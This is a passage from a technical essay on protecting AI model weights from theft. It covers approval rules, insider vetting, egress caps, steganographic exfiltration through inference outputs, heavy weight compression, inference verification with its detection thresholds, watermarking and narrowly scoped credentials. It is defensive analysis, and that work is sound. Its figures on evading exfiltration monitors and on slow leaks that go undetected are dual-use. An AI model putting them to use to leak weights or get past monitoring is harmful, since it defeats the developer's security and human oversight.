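With approvers this careless, requiring a second person's approval when 50 people have access helps about as much as cutting the list to 10 and letting each of them act alone. Cutting the list is more dependable because it doesn't rely on anyone's attention. The laboratory should do both, but cut the list first.

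The 20% figure also applies only if a thief asks just once. If she can ask five different colleagues, the chance that at least one says yes is 67%, and the risk for 50 people rises to 3.3%. A refusal should therefore be reported to the security team and to every later approver, so that she can't simply try someone else.

The laboratory can also reduce the chance that two compromised people approve each other's requests. If the system picks each approver at random from the other 49 people, a request has a 1 in 49 chance of reaching the accomplice. The SL5 rule also helps. If 5 of the 50 people are custodians and every operation needs one of them, only 235 of the 1,225 possible pairs can steal the weights, which reduces the 0.12% to about 0.02%.

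### When people fail together

All of these figures assume that one person being compromised doesn't make it more likely that another is. This assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation, and it affects the two-person figures most.

If every employee's laptop runs the same software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it may take over dozens of accounts in an afternoon. If the chance of this is 0.5% a year, the annual risk of a theft that needs two people is at least 0.5%, about four times the figure in the table, however carefully each of them behaves. Physical security keys help if each approval requires someone to touch a key and see what they are approving on a screen the attacker doesn't control.

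A manager can also press a subordinate to approve something quickly, and friends do each other favours. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge told Google that Ding had asked for this while he was travelling, according to the indictment quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. That account gives no indication that the colleague knew about the theft. The laboratory's calculation would count this person as an honest approver who accepted a bad request, and a friend of the requester may well do so more than 20% of the time. This is another reason to choose approvers at random, preferably from a different team. NIST, the American standards agency whose security controls the SL5 draft builds on, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

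The result also depends on the assumed 0.1% chance that any one person is compromised. If an attacker can raise that chance to 1%, the yearly risk is about 39% when any of the 50 people can act alone and about 9% when two must act together. Requiring a second person then reduces the risk by a factor of about 4, compared with 40 in the first calculation, so the rule helps least against the attackers who are best at recruiting and blackmailing people.

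### Approvers who stop reading

Approvers are likely to grow careless if they see too many requests and almost none are bad. If each of the 50 people asked for access once every working day, they would make about 12,500 requests a year. At the assumed rate of compromise, and with one attempt per compromised person, approvers would see a bad request about once every 20 years, after some 250,000 good ones.

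The weight service reduces this problem more than training could. If queries, fine-tuning and approved measurements no longer require access to the weights, only exports and changes to the service itself need a second person's approval. That might be a few dozen requests a year, each unusual enough to justify a phone call.

The approver should also see facts that come from the system, because a requester who writes "routine migration, same as last time" may be lying. The system can show that the request covers 1 terabyte, that the destination is new and that the permission would last nine hours. The laboratory could then send some fake bad requests to measure how often its approvers accept them, instead of assuming 20%.

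Code changes are harder to judge than exports. An approver can check an export's destination in a minute, but a few lines of code that leak weights slowly may look like ordinary logging. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its security infrastructure, along with cryptographic signatures that tie each change to its author. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. This can leave reviewers more time for important changes, but someone who finds a way to fool the model can use it repeatedly. A person should therefore still read every change to the weight service.

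### People who can change the rule

Whoever administers the software that runs an approval workflow may be able to turn off the approval requirement, add an approver, or create a second account to approve their own request. A helpdesk employee who can issue a replacement security key for a custodian's account could pose as that custodian.

Suppose the laboratory has 10 people who need a second approver, plus 2 administrators who can each switch off that requirement. By the table's last row, the 10 contribute a yearly risk of 0.2%. The administrators, who aren't on the access list but can act alone, contribute another 0.2%, which doubles the risk.

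The two-person rule therefore has to cover changes to the approval process. Editing the list of approvers, replacing a custodian's security key and releasing new code for the approval system should all need a second person's approval, just as an export does. The rule also has to cover the laboratory's main account with its cloud provider, which can usually override all the controls beneath it.

Splitting a key is most useful here. The laboratory can split the key that signs changes to the list of approved software, but not the key that decrypts the weights in daily use, because the key service has to release that one whenever an approved machine starts. The 4 engineers can then prepare a new version of the weight service, but it won't receive the weights until two custodians have combined their parts of the signing key to sign for it. An administrator has no setting that turns this requirement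 off. Someone still has to build the device that combines the parts, and the custodians have to know what they are signing, so a careless approver remains a problem.

### Emergencies

NIST advises organisations to consider the risks of requiring two people to approve an action when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. An ordinary outage at night raises a milder version of the same problem. If the only approver is asleep, staff will want a way around the rule, and an attacker could also use any bypass the laboratory gives them.

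Requiring a second person's approval only for actions that widen access avoids much of the difficulty of a two-person rule. Any one person on duty should be able to revoke a permission, stop an export or shut down the weight service. A false alarm then wastes some hours of work, but waiting for approval during a theft could let the thief take the model.

One engineer can safely restore service alone if the laboratory prepares a restart procedure in advance. The procedure does nothing except load the encrypted weights onto approved machines, so it doesn't give her a copy.

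In rare emergencies, such as a flooded data centre, someone may need to export the weights or change the approved software, so the laboratory needs enough approvers on call. If each approver answers within ten minutes 80% of the time, the chance that nobody answers in that time is 20% with one on call and 0.8% with three, assuming the same outage doesn't cut off all their phones. A laboratory can reasonably keep three on call, which makes an emergency password that lets one person act alone hard to justify.

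If the laboratory still keeps an emergency password, it should store it in two sealed parts, alert several people whenever someone uses it, and replace it the day after each use. RAND is concerned that attackers might cause an outage on purpose, which is a reason to investigate each use even when the emergency was real.

### Vetting the people who remain

The people who can approve exports or sign new software are the obvious targets for bribery or blackmail, so the laboratory will want to vet them. Thiergart and colleagues propose screening that they call the strongest private approximation of a government security clearance. Every employee fills in a background form modelled on the US government's SF-86, and the employer checks it against sources that a private company may lawfully use. At the top two levels, the employer also interviews the employee and their referees. It repeats the screening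 every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

The obligations also grow with the level. The third level adds limits on second jobs and a duty to report foreign contacts, the fourth requires notice of travel, and the fifth restricts people after they leave. Ding would have had a lot to declare under such rules, because according to the first indictment, he spent five months in China in 2022 and 2023, meeting investors for a company there while Google employed him. But the rules work only if people answer truthfully or someone checks, and the same indictment alleges that he was already breaking his employment agreement and Google's code of conduct.

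NIST says there is compelling evidence that some kinds of insider crime often follow warning signs at work, such as lasting disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues. It also warns that searching personnel records for these signs could raise serious privacy concerns. A laboratory with 20 custodians can monitor them closely with their informed agreement. Monitoring all 600 staff this way would be much harder to defend and would produce many false alarms for each real thief.

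This sort of vetting is probably worthwhile against criminals and competitors, but it is much weaker against states. A private employer can't search intelligence files for a candidate's contacts, and an employee with a clean background can still be coerced later by a threat to their family. The attacker SL5 is meant to stop may have the equivalent of 1,000 people, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion, which is enough to offer each of 20 custodians $50 million.

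Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is inherently limited, and they leave open whether SL5 is possible without government help, such as shared intelligence, classified contracts or new legal powers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some measures for protecting know-how against the most capable states might need government support and years of preparation. On the published evidence, a laboratory that relies on private vetting alone has no good grounds for claiming that its custodians would withstand a state's top-priority operation.

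A laboratory should plan for the possibility that one custodian is working for someone else. Thiergart and colleagues give this as the reason dual authorization is so important. If two custodians are working for someone else, they can approve an export together, and every record will look correct. The laboratory's remaining advantage is then the time it takes to move a terabyte.

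## Capping how much data can leave

An egress cap limits how much data can leave a protected system in a given time, regardless of who sends it or what permission they have. It therefore still works when the access rules have failed, such as when two corrupt custodians approve an export.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic argument that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. This limit does little to protect a design document or a customer list, which is small enough to slip out among ordinary traffic. But the laboratory's weight file is 1 terabyte, as large as 330 million pages of text from the model at about 3 kilobytes each.

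*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits a 2024 proposal by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the idea of using upload limits against model theft. It also points out their main weakness, that they help less if weights are easy to compress.

### Anthropic's controls and the SL5 draft

Anthropic announced preliminary egress controls in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections. They restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights, and security systems can block unusual-looking traffic. The company expected to lower the limits over time, until even a thief who had taken over much of its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. An early benefit was that the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic also described the controls as a step towards keeping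 weights on networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that the controls make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The company's next risk report still included egress limits among ten weight-security controls, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten, without indicating which six. None of these accounts gives the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

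In the stricter SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap on everything that leaves a weight enclave, so that the cap holds even if nobody notices an attempt to steal the weights. An administrator could loosen a software limit from a keyboard, but changing the hardware should require entering a room where two people must be present. The draft's main stated assumption is that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where that isn't true, the laboratory needs other controls.

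### How long a theft takes

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model a thief who has taken over a public inference server and hides the weights in its answers to accounts he controls. The number of days he needs is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

An attacker who hides a model's weights in its outputs needs T = cM / (sEN) days to send them all. The numerator is the amount of data he has to send, where M is the model's size in bits and c is the fraction that remains after compression. The denominator is the amount he can send in a day, where E is the number of bits each account receives daily, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a chance p of noticing him on any given day, his chance of finishing unnoticed is (1 − p)ᵀ.

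Brown and colleagues estimated these values for a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights. They assumed at most 200,000 accounts, at most 10% of the output usable for hidden data, and a 0.1% chance of detection per day. The following results use their highest estimates.

| What each account receives per day | Time for a full-size copy | Chance of finishing unnoticed | Time for a copy 1/32 the size | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
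|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.25% | 188 days | 83% |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 99.4% | about 4 hours | almost 100% |

The type of output matters even more than compression. Half an hour of speech is about 1,000 times as much data as the ten pages of text, so a cap high enough to allow speech also lets a thief take out far more data.

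The model is better for comparing defences than for predicting thefts. The 0.1% figure is an assumption that stays the same however much data the thief moves, although Brown and colleagues acknowledge that moving more may make the thief easier to notice. They also leave out the computation needed to compress the weights on the victim's servers, which could expose the thief.

The second formula also shows why a cap needs good monitoring. Suppose the laboratory's cap makes a theft take a year. If its security team has a 1% chance per day of noticing the theft, the thief has a 2.6% chance of finishing. If the team's daily chance is 0.1%, the thief's chance of finishing rises to 69%.

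### How small a stolen copy can be

Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed version has to work quickly. A thief can accept much heavier compression because he can spend time and computing power restoring the model afterwards. Brown and colleagues tested how far two small open models could be compressed this way, and scored the restored models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%.

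| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 (original) | – | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| 7 billion weights | 16 (original) | – | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% |

The paper's main result is that the smaller model lost only 1.6 points on the exam when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. The paper describes this as 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The exam score also slightly understates the loss in quality, since the compressed model's error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69.

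The larger model lost much more, even though it was compressed less. This may be because it got only a twentieth as much restoration training, but the result is hardly evidence that large models are easier to compress. Brown and colleagues suggest that they are, and that a thief might shrink a 70-billion-weight model by a factor of 160. They based this figure on the average difference between the original and compressed weights, and didn't have the resources to run full evaluations of the compressed model. Weights that are close to the originals on average don't guarantee a model that works.

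Our laboratory's model has about 500 billion weights, far more than any of these. It seems sensible to plan for 16-fold compression, because a cap that is too loose could let someone steal the model. The 160-fold figure is a reason to leave a margin, but nobody has shown that a copy compressed that much would be worth stealing.

### Setting the laboratory's cap

The next table shows how long the laboratory's file would take to leave if a thief could use the whole cap.

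| Cap on outbound data | Full file, 1 terabyte | Compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days |
| 16 kilobits per second | 16 years | 1 year |

At 10 megabits per second, which is slow for a home internet connection, a thief could take the compressed copy overnight. To make the theft take a year, the laboratory would have to lower the cap to about 16 kilobits per second. Even at that rate, the theft would take only about five weeks if the 160-fold compression worked.

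At roughly 32 bits per token, a cap of 16 kilobits per second allows 500 tokens of text per second, or 43 million a day. Shared equally among the laboratory's 612 staff and partners, that is about 70,000 tokens each, more than most people would want to read in a day. A public service with a million daily users could give each of them only 43 tokens, or about two sentences, so a cap this tight suits an internal enclave far better. Even in the laboratory, five AI agents writing 100 tokens per second each would use the whole allowance, and one partner with a busy product built on the model might too.

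The cap has to cover the enclave's total traffic, because a separate limit on each server might miss a leak spread across many servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights.

A tight cap also blocks the laboratory's own large transfers. If sending the model over the network would take 16 years, the engineer who moves it to new machines once a year has to carry it on an encrypted disk.

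A cap does little to protect the key, so the encrypted weights should be behind the cap too. If the laboratory kept them in ordinary storage, as key release allows, a thief could copy them at full speed and would then need only the key.

### Fitting more work under the cap

Much of the data that crosses the boundary doesn't need to. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving systems that handle a lot of data into the enclave and sending out totals instead of individual results. The probe in our researcher's interpretability job worked this way, since terabytes of activations stayed inside and a score of 92% came out. They also suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave. If reasoning makes up nine tenths of the model's output, ten times as many answers then fit under the same cap. For AI-run experiments, the restricted model could send out a short plan for less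 capable models to carry out.

The laboratory can also compress the text itself. In their 2026 paper, Rinberg and colleagues start from about 17 bits per token, which is enough to send any token as a number instead of as letters. Using a small language model tuned to the subject of the conversation, they compressed chat text to about a tenth of that size without losing any of it. With that compression, 16 kilobits per second would carry nearly 10,000 tokens each second. However, the computers on both sides of the boundary have to calculate exactly the same probabilities, because a tiny difference in rounding can make the rest of a message unreadable.

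Their more radical idea is to let the strongest model send only yes or no. A smaller model outside the enclave drafts an answer and asks ten questions about it, so the strong model's replies total ten bits. Across eight sets of test problems, the small model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed but the strong model could solve. But ten bits are a poor substitute for access to the strong model, because most of this improvement came from asking the questions. When the small model answered them itself, its results were between 9 points worse and 4 points better than with the strong model's help. The strong model also had the correct solutions, which it wouldn't have in real use.

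### Checking answers against the model

A public service can't operate at only 500 tokens per second, so it needs to reduce the share of its traffic that a thief can use. Inference verification is meant to do this by checking that the answers leaving a server are the ones the model would have produced.

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second server with the same model, prompt and seed should make nearly the same choices. If a compromised server alters its answers to carry hidden data, some of its tokens will differ from the second server's.

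1. The service logs each prompt, answer and seed in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed.
2. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample and works out which tokens the model should have chosen. It can check a finished answer in one pass, which is several times cheaper than writing it.
3. The security team investigates answers that contain too many unlikely tokens.

Honest servers don't match perfectly either. Chips add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding and can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. In the 2025 experiments, about 2% of tokens could change this way. To avoid detection, an attacker has to stay within this variation.

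Rinberg and colleagues calculated that, for a model with 30 billion weights, the information that could still get through was less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model through about a terabyte of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of one. This comparison assumes that the thief could otherwise use every bit of the traffic. Brown and colleagues assume that hidden data takes up at most a tenth of it anyway, which would make the improvement closer to 20 times.

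It is unclear how many false alarms to expect, because the paper gives the false alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate is per token, our laboratory's 43 million tokens a day would produce either 430,000 or 4,300 false alarms daily.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a rule that raises the alarm at the first token the 2025 method classes as dangerous. The rule raised a false alarm in nearly every series of 250 harmless answers and completely missed one of the two simulated attacks. The 2025 paper did not specify how to combine the evidence from many tokens, so this rule is only one way to use its method.

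Their own test adds up weak evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often harmless answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly each answer changes the score. If q is 10% and λ is 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. On harmless traffic the multiplier averages 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If an attack raises the share of suspicious answers to 40%, the score typically passes 200 after about 20 answers.

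The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. A score that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of getting that high, however long the monitoring lasts. Adding a 0.5% chance that the estimate of q is bad, the total chance of any false alarm is at most 1%. This bound holds only while the prompts, model and hardware resemble those used to estimate q, so the laboratory would have to recalibrate whenever they change.

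On four open models with up to 32 billion weights, the test caught every simulated attack by a server that didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seed can imitate innocent mismatches much better. Against such an attacker, the test caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token on one model but did not catch one of 0.030 on another within 250 answers. At 500 tokens per second, the missed leak would take about 1,000 years to carry the laboratory's compressed weights but only 17 seconds to carry a 256-bit key. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that limiting leaks to such slow rates may delay the theft of weights but leave small secrets exposed.

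Verification depends on more assumptions than a cap does. The 2025 paper assumes that the checking server and the log are honest, and that the attacker can't predict which answers will be checked and has no covert channel. The checking server also holds another copy of the weights, which the laboratory has to protect.

If everything works, the laboratory could raise its cap 200-fold, to 3.2 megabits per second, and a theft would still take a year. But if the verification then failed, an attacker could steal the compressed copy in under two days. It is safer to keep the enclave's tight cap, treat verification as an extra safeguard, and rely on it more heavily only for a public service that has no better choice.

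### Marking the weights

Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of changing the weights themselves. One was training a model to resist compression, which made it only 3–10% harder to compress. Another was regularly rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. This looked weak because a thief could undo much of the rearrangement.

They thought the third, a forensic watermark, was the most promising. It is a hidden message in the weights, here 128 bits that record when and where a copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They marked a single layer of a small model and didn't test whether someone could remove the mark on purpose. A thief who compresses the weights changes nearly all of them, which might damage the mark.

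The laboratory could put a different watermark in the main file, the backup and each enclave's copy. If the model then appeared on a public forum, as Meta's and Mistral's did, investigators would know which copy it came from and whose access to examine. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, and it doesn't help if the thief runs the model privately, because the laboratory needs the stolen weights to read it.

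### Ways out that avoid the network

A network cap does not stop someone from carrying data out on a disk. Brown and colleagues exclude thieves who can plug in a USB drive, and the 2025 verification paper excludes stolen hardware and uploads through a developer's laptop. Copying the full terabyte to a fast portable drive can take under 20 minutes, while sending it out under the laboratory's cap would take 16 years. The enclave's machines should therefore have no usable ports for removable media, and old disks should be destroyed on site.

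The engineer's encrypted disk is an export like any other, so it needs the same approval, and its key should travel separately.

Some network routes are easy to overlook, such as a backup line, a connection for remote maintenance, or a system that sends error logs to a vendor. Their traffic needs to pass through the same cap. A single uncapped line at 1 gigabit per second would carry out the full weight file in a little over two hours.

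## Issuing credentials that can be narrowed but not widened

The laboratory's 12 partners only need to send queries and receive answers, which doesn't require entering the weight enclave. Model providers usually allow this by giving each customer an API key, a long random string that the customer's program sends with every request. The provider uses the string to find the customer's account, then answers. An API key is a bearer credential, so anyone who copies it can use it, and it often stays valid until someone cancels it.

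### How long-lived credentials fail

In early 2025, an xAI employee published code containing an API key on GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key gave access to at least 60 fine-tuned and private models, including an unreleased version of Grok and several that xAI had apparently adapted for SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for exposed credentials, alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked 59 days later, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The code disappeared from GitHub within hours.

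The key worked under the employee's own identity, so it gave access to every model the account could reach, though the employee's script may have needed only one. In July, KrebsOnSecurity reported that a US government employee had accidentally published another xAI key, which gave access to more than four dozen models.

Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of private data through a credential that could have been much narrower. To share some image-recognition models, they posted a link on GitHub that contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed string that grants access to files in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Whoever creates a token chooses which files it covers, what the holder may do with them and when it expires.

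According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, this token covered the whole storage account, which also held backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and over 30,000 internal messages. The token gave full control rather than read-only access, so a stranger could have replaced the shared models with files that ran malicious code on users' computers when loaded. Microsoft said the leak exposed no customer data (Fortune, 2023).

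The researchers posted the link in July 2020 with a token that expired on 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, someone extended the expiry date to October 2051, presumably because the link had stopped working. Wiz, a cloud security company, found the token in June 2023, and Microsoft invalidated it two days later. Administrators had no list of tokens to check, because a user's browser creates this kind of token from the account's key and Azure keeps no record of it. Cancelling one such token requires replacing the account's key, which also invalidates every other token signed with it.

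In May and June 2023, a hacking group with ties to China got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had stolen a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, so it could make tokens for other people's accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable.

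Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But staff replaced these keys by hand, and stopped in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys. The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the checking software let it open accounts at companies and government departments too. The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

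### A macaroon for one project and one hour

A macaroon is a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. The idea comes from *Macaroons* (2014), by Birgisson, Politz and colleagues. A macaroon has an identifier, a list of restrictions and a signature made with HMAC, a standard function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone who has the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work out the key from the message and the code.

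sig₀ = HMAC(root key, identifier)

sigₙ₊₁ = HMAC(sigₙ, restriction)

The laboratory computes the first signature with a root key stored only in its own service. Each signature then becomes the key for computing the next, and the macaroon contains only the latest signature.

Suppose a partner has a macaroon for the restricted model and wants a contractor's program to use the model for an hour on a single project. The laboratory has already done the first two steps in this table, and the partner does the other three. The signatures are invented and much shorter than real ones, which might have 128 bits, or 32 characters.

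| Who adds it | Text | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | identifier: partner 7 | HMAC(root key, text) = 5c1e |
| Laboratory | model = restricted-1 | HMAC(5c1e, text) = a930 |
| Partner | project = translation | HMAC(a930, text) = 07fb |
| Partner | daily quota = 200,000 tokens of text | HMAC(07fb, text) = e264 |
| Partner | time is before 15:00 on 4 December | HMAC(e264, text) = 38d9 |

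The partner sends the contractor the five lines of text and the signature 38d9. It keeps its own macaroon, which has the signature a930.

At 14:20 the contractor's program sends a query with its macaroon attached. The laboratory's service finds the root key for partner 7, recomputes the five signatures and compares the last one with 38d9. If they match, nobody has altered the text. The service then checks that the query meets every restriction and passes it to the model.

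Suppose the contractor wants to continue after 15:00. If he deletes the macaroon's last line, he needs the signature e264, which he has never seen and can't calculate from 38d9. Trying every possible 128-bit value at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10 billion billion years. Changing 15:00 to 23:00 doesn't work either, because he would need e264 as the key to sign the changed line. He can use 38d9 as the key to add a line that sets the limit at 23:00, but the 15:00 limit still applies because the query has to meet all the restrictions.

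This doesn't help if the partner carelessly sends the contractor its own macaroon. Microsoft's researchers could also have limited their token to one folder, but didn't. The laboratory should therefore add the most important restrictions itself, including an expiry time, before it gives a partner a macaroon.

### What the service has to check

A macaroon allows everything that its restrictions don't rule out. If the laboratory later offers fine-tuning at the same address, the contractor's macaroon would allow that too, because none of its restrictions limits operations. Birgisson and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a storage service adds a command for deleting files, and suggest refusing the command unless a macaroon explicitly permits it. The laboratory could do the same, and could add "operation = query" to each macaroon it issues to a partner.

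Quotas are harder to enforce than time limits because the service has to keep count. If it kept a separate count for each final signature, the contractor could get extra quota by adding pointless restrictions. A limit of 14:59 gives one new signature, a limit of 14:58 gives another, and each would come with its own 200,000 tokens of text. But every macaroon he makes this way still has e264 in its chain, and the service recomputes that value whenever it checks one. If the service counts usage under e264, all the copies share one quota. It should store only a fingerprint of e264, since the contractor could remove the time limit if he found the real value in a log.

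Some conditions depend on facts the laboratory doesn't have, such as whether the contractor still works for the partner. For these, Birgisson and colleagues use a restriction that another service has to confirm, which here could be the partner's login service.

1. The partner picks a new random key and adds a restriction containing two encrypted copies of it. Only the login service can open one copy, and only the laboratory's service can open the other.
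2. The contractor's program sends the first copy to the login service, which checks that he still has an account.
3. If he does, the login service uses the key to sign a second macaroon, which expires after five minutes.
4. The program sends both macaroons to the laboratory. The laboratory's service opens its copy of the key and uses it to check the second macaroon.

The laboratory doesn't need a connection to the partner's login service and doesn't learn the contractor's name. When the partner closes his account, he loses access to the model within five minutes.

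### Biscuit, token exchange and tokens bound to their holder

The main drawback of macaroons is that a server needs the root key to check one, and anyone with the root key can issue a macaroon without restrictions. Anyone who can verify macaroons can therefore also forge them, as Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP*. This matters little if a single well-protected service checks all the laboratory's queries, but much more if the laboratory spreads the checking over many servers, some of them in other companies' data centres.

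Biscuit, a newer token format, avoids this problem by using public-key signatures, which only someone with the private key can make but anyone with the public key can check. A Biscuit token is a chain of signed blocks, and each block includes the public key for checking the next one. The holder gets the private key for one further block, so he can add restrictions but can't change the earlier ones. A server needs only the laboratory's public key to check the chain, so an intruder who takes over the server can't forge tokens.

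Biscuit tokens are somewhat larger than macaroons. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes in Prakash's Biscuit-based system, compared with about 119 bytes in *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026), which uses macaroons for a similar purpose. Veski and colleagues chose macaroons partly for speed, but speed is a weak reason for the laboratory to do so. A complete request in their prototype took 10.8 seconds, about 10 of them for the language model, and Prakash's system can check a chain of five delegations in less than a millisecond.

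Token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, is part of OAuth, a widely used set of standards for giving programs access to online services. The partner sends its token to the laboratory's authorization server and requests a narrower one for the contractor. The server can refuse, and the laboratory can keep a record of every token it issues. With macaroons and Biscuit, by contrast, the laboratory doesn't find out about the contractor's token until he uses it, and may not find out even then.

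But token exchange requires a network request each time someone narrows a token. Veski and colleagues measured 0.3 milliseconds for the operation itself, compared with 0.01 for a macaroon. Token exchange also lacks the mathematical guarantee that a new token is no wider than the old one, so a server with a mistake in its policy can issue a wider one.

Anyone who steals one of these tokens can normally use it. The laboratory can prevent this by binding the token to a private key that the holder never sends. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an extension to OAuth, does this.

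1. The partner's program creates a pair of keys, and the laboratory puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
2. For each request, the program uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the address, the time and a number that it uses only once.
3. The laboratory's service checks that signature as well as the token. If someone copies the whole request and sends it again, the service can recognise the number and refuse.

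Mutual TLS serves the same purpose. The program proves that it has the private key when it opens an encrypted connection, so it doesn't need to sign each request.

| Credential | Who can narrow it | Who can verify it | What a thief can do | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API key | The issuer | The issuer | Use everything the key allows | Cancel the key |
| Macaroon | Any holder, offline | Services with the root key | Use what the restrictions allow | Delete its root key, or require an online check |
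| Biscuit | Any holder, offline | Anyone with the public key | Use what the restrictions allow | Put it on a list that every verifier checks |
| OAuth token from an exchange | The authorization server | Services that trust that server | Use what the new token allows | Require an online check, and refuse further exchanges |
| Token bound by DPoP or mutual TLS | Depends on the type of token | Same as for the unbound token, with an extra check of the holder's key | Nothing without the private key | Same as for the unbound token |

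Expiry ends access in every row, if the issuer sets a date.

Binding wouldn't have helped xAI if the employee had published the private key in the same file as the token. The key should therefore be in hardware that can sign with it but can't reveal it. An intruder who controls the partner's computer can still make the hardware sign his requests, but only while he has that control. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an engineer's device when Microsoft bought the engineer's company in 2020. In 2021 the group captured a login token and replayed it to enter Microsoft's corporate network as that engineer. A bound token might have forced the group to keep working through the device, where someone would have been more likely to notice.

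The laboratory can issue credentials that holders can both narrow and bind to a particular key. Birgisson and colleagues describe a restriction that requires each request to be signed with a particular private key. The partner could add this restriction for the contractor's key, which would make the macaroon useless to anyone without that key.

In slides for a talk on macaroons, Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them and calls the most common software library quirky. For 12 partners who rarely delegate, OAuth tokens with DPoP are probably easier, since ready-made software exists and the laboratory can see each new token. Macaroons or Biscuit make more sense for a partner that starts thousands of short jobs a day and wants a separate credential for each. Madden also shows that a macaroon can serve as an OAuth token, with its restrictions using OAuth's standard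 fields.

### Short expiry or an online check

A server that checks tokens entirely on its own can't detect when one has been cancelled, so the laboratory can make tokens expire quickly or have the server look up each one in a central record. This table gives the longest time a thief could use a bearer token stolen just after the laboratory issued it.

| Design | Partner reports the theft after 10 minutes | Nobody notices for 59 days |
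|---|---|---|
| No expiry, online check | 10 minutes | 59 days |
| One-hour expiry, no check | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Five-minute expiry, no check | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| One-hour expiry and online check | 10 minutes | 1 hour |

The first xAI leak left a key exposed for 59 days. An online check for cancelled keys would not have helped during that time, because nobody at xAI had cancelled it. A one-hour expiry would have cut the exposure by a factor of about 1,400, even if nobody had noticed the leak.

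Very short lifetimes make the partners dependent on the service that issues the tokens. A program that renews each token halfway through the token's lifetime can keep working through a 30-minute outage of that service if tokens last an hour, but only a two-and-a-half-minute outage if they last five minutes. The number of renewals is hardly a problem, since 12 programs that each renew every five minutes make only about 3,500 requests a day.

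The online check also adds little load or delay for this laboratory. If each partner sends 10,000 queries a day, the service makes 120,000 checks a day, or about 1.4 per second. If a check takes 5 milliseconds and the model takes 5 seconds to answer, the check adds 0.1% to the waiting time. The service has to look up the partner's quota anyway, so the laboratory should use both a one-hour expiry and an online check.

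If the central record is unavailable, the service should refuse queries to a restricted model, since an attacker could otherwise disable the record to keep using a cancelled token. A copy of the record on each server, updated every minute, would avoid most interruptions, but a cancelled token might work for another minute.

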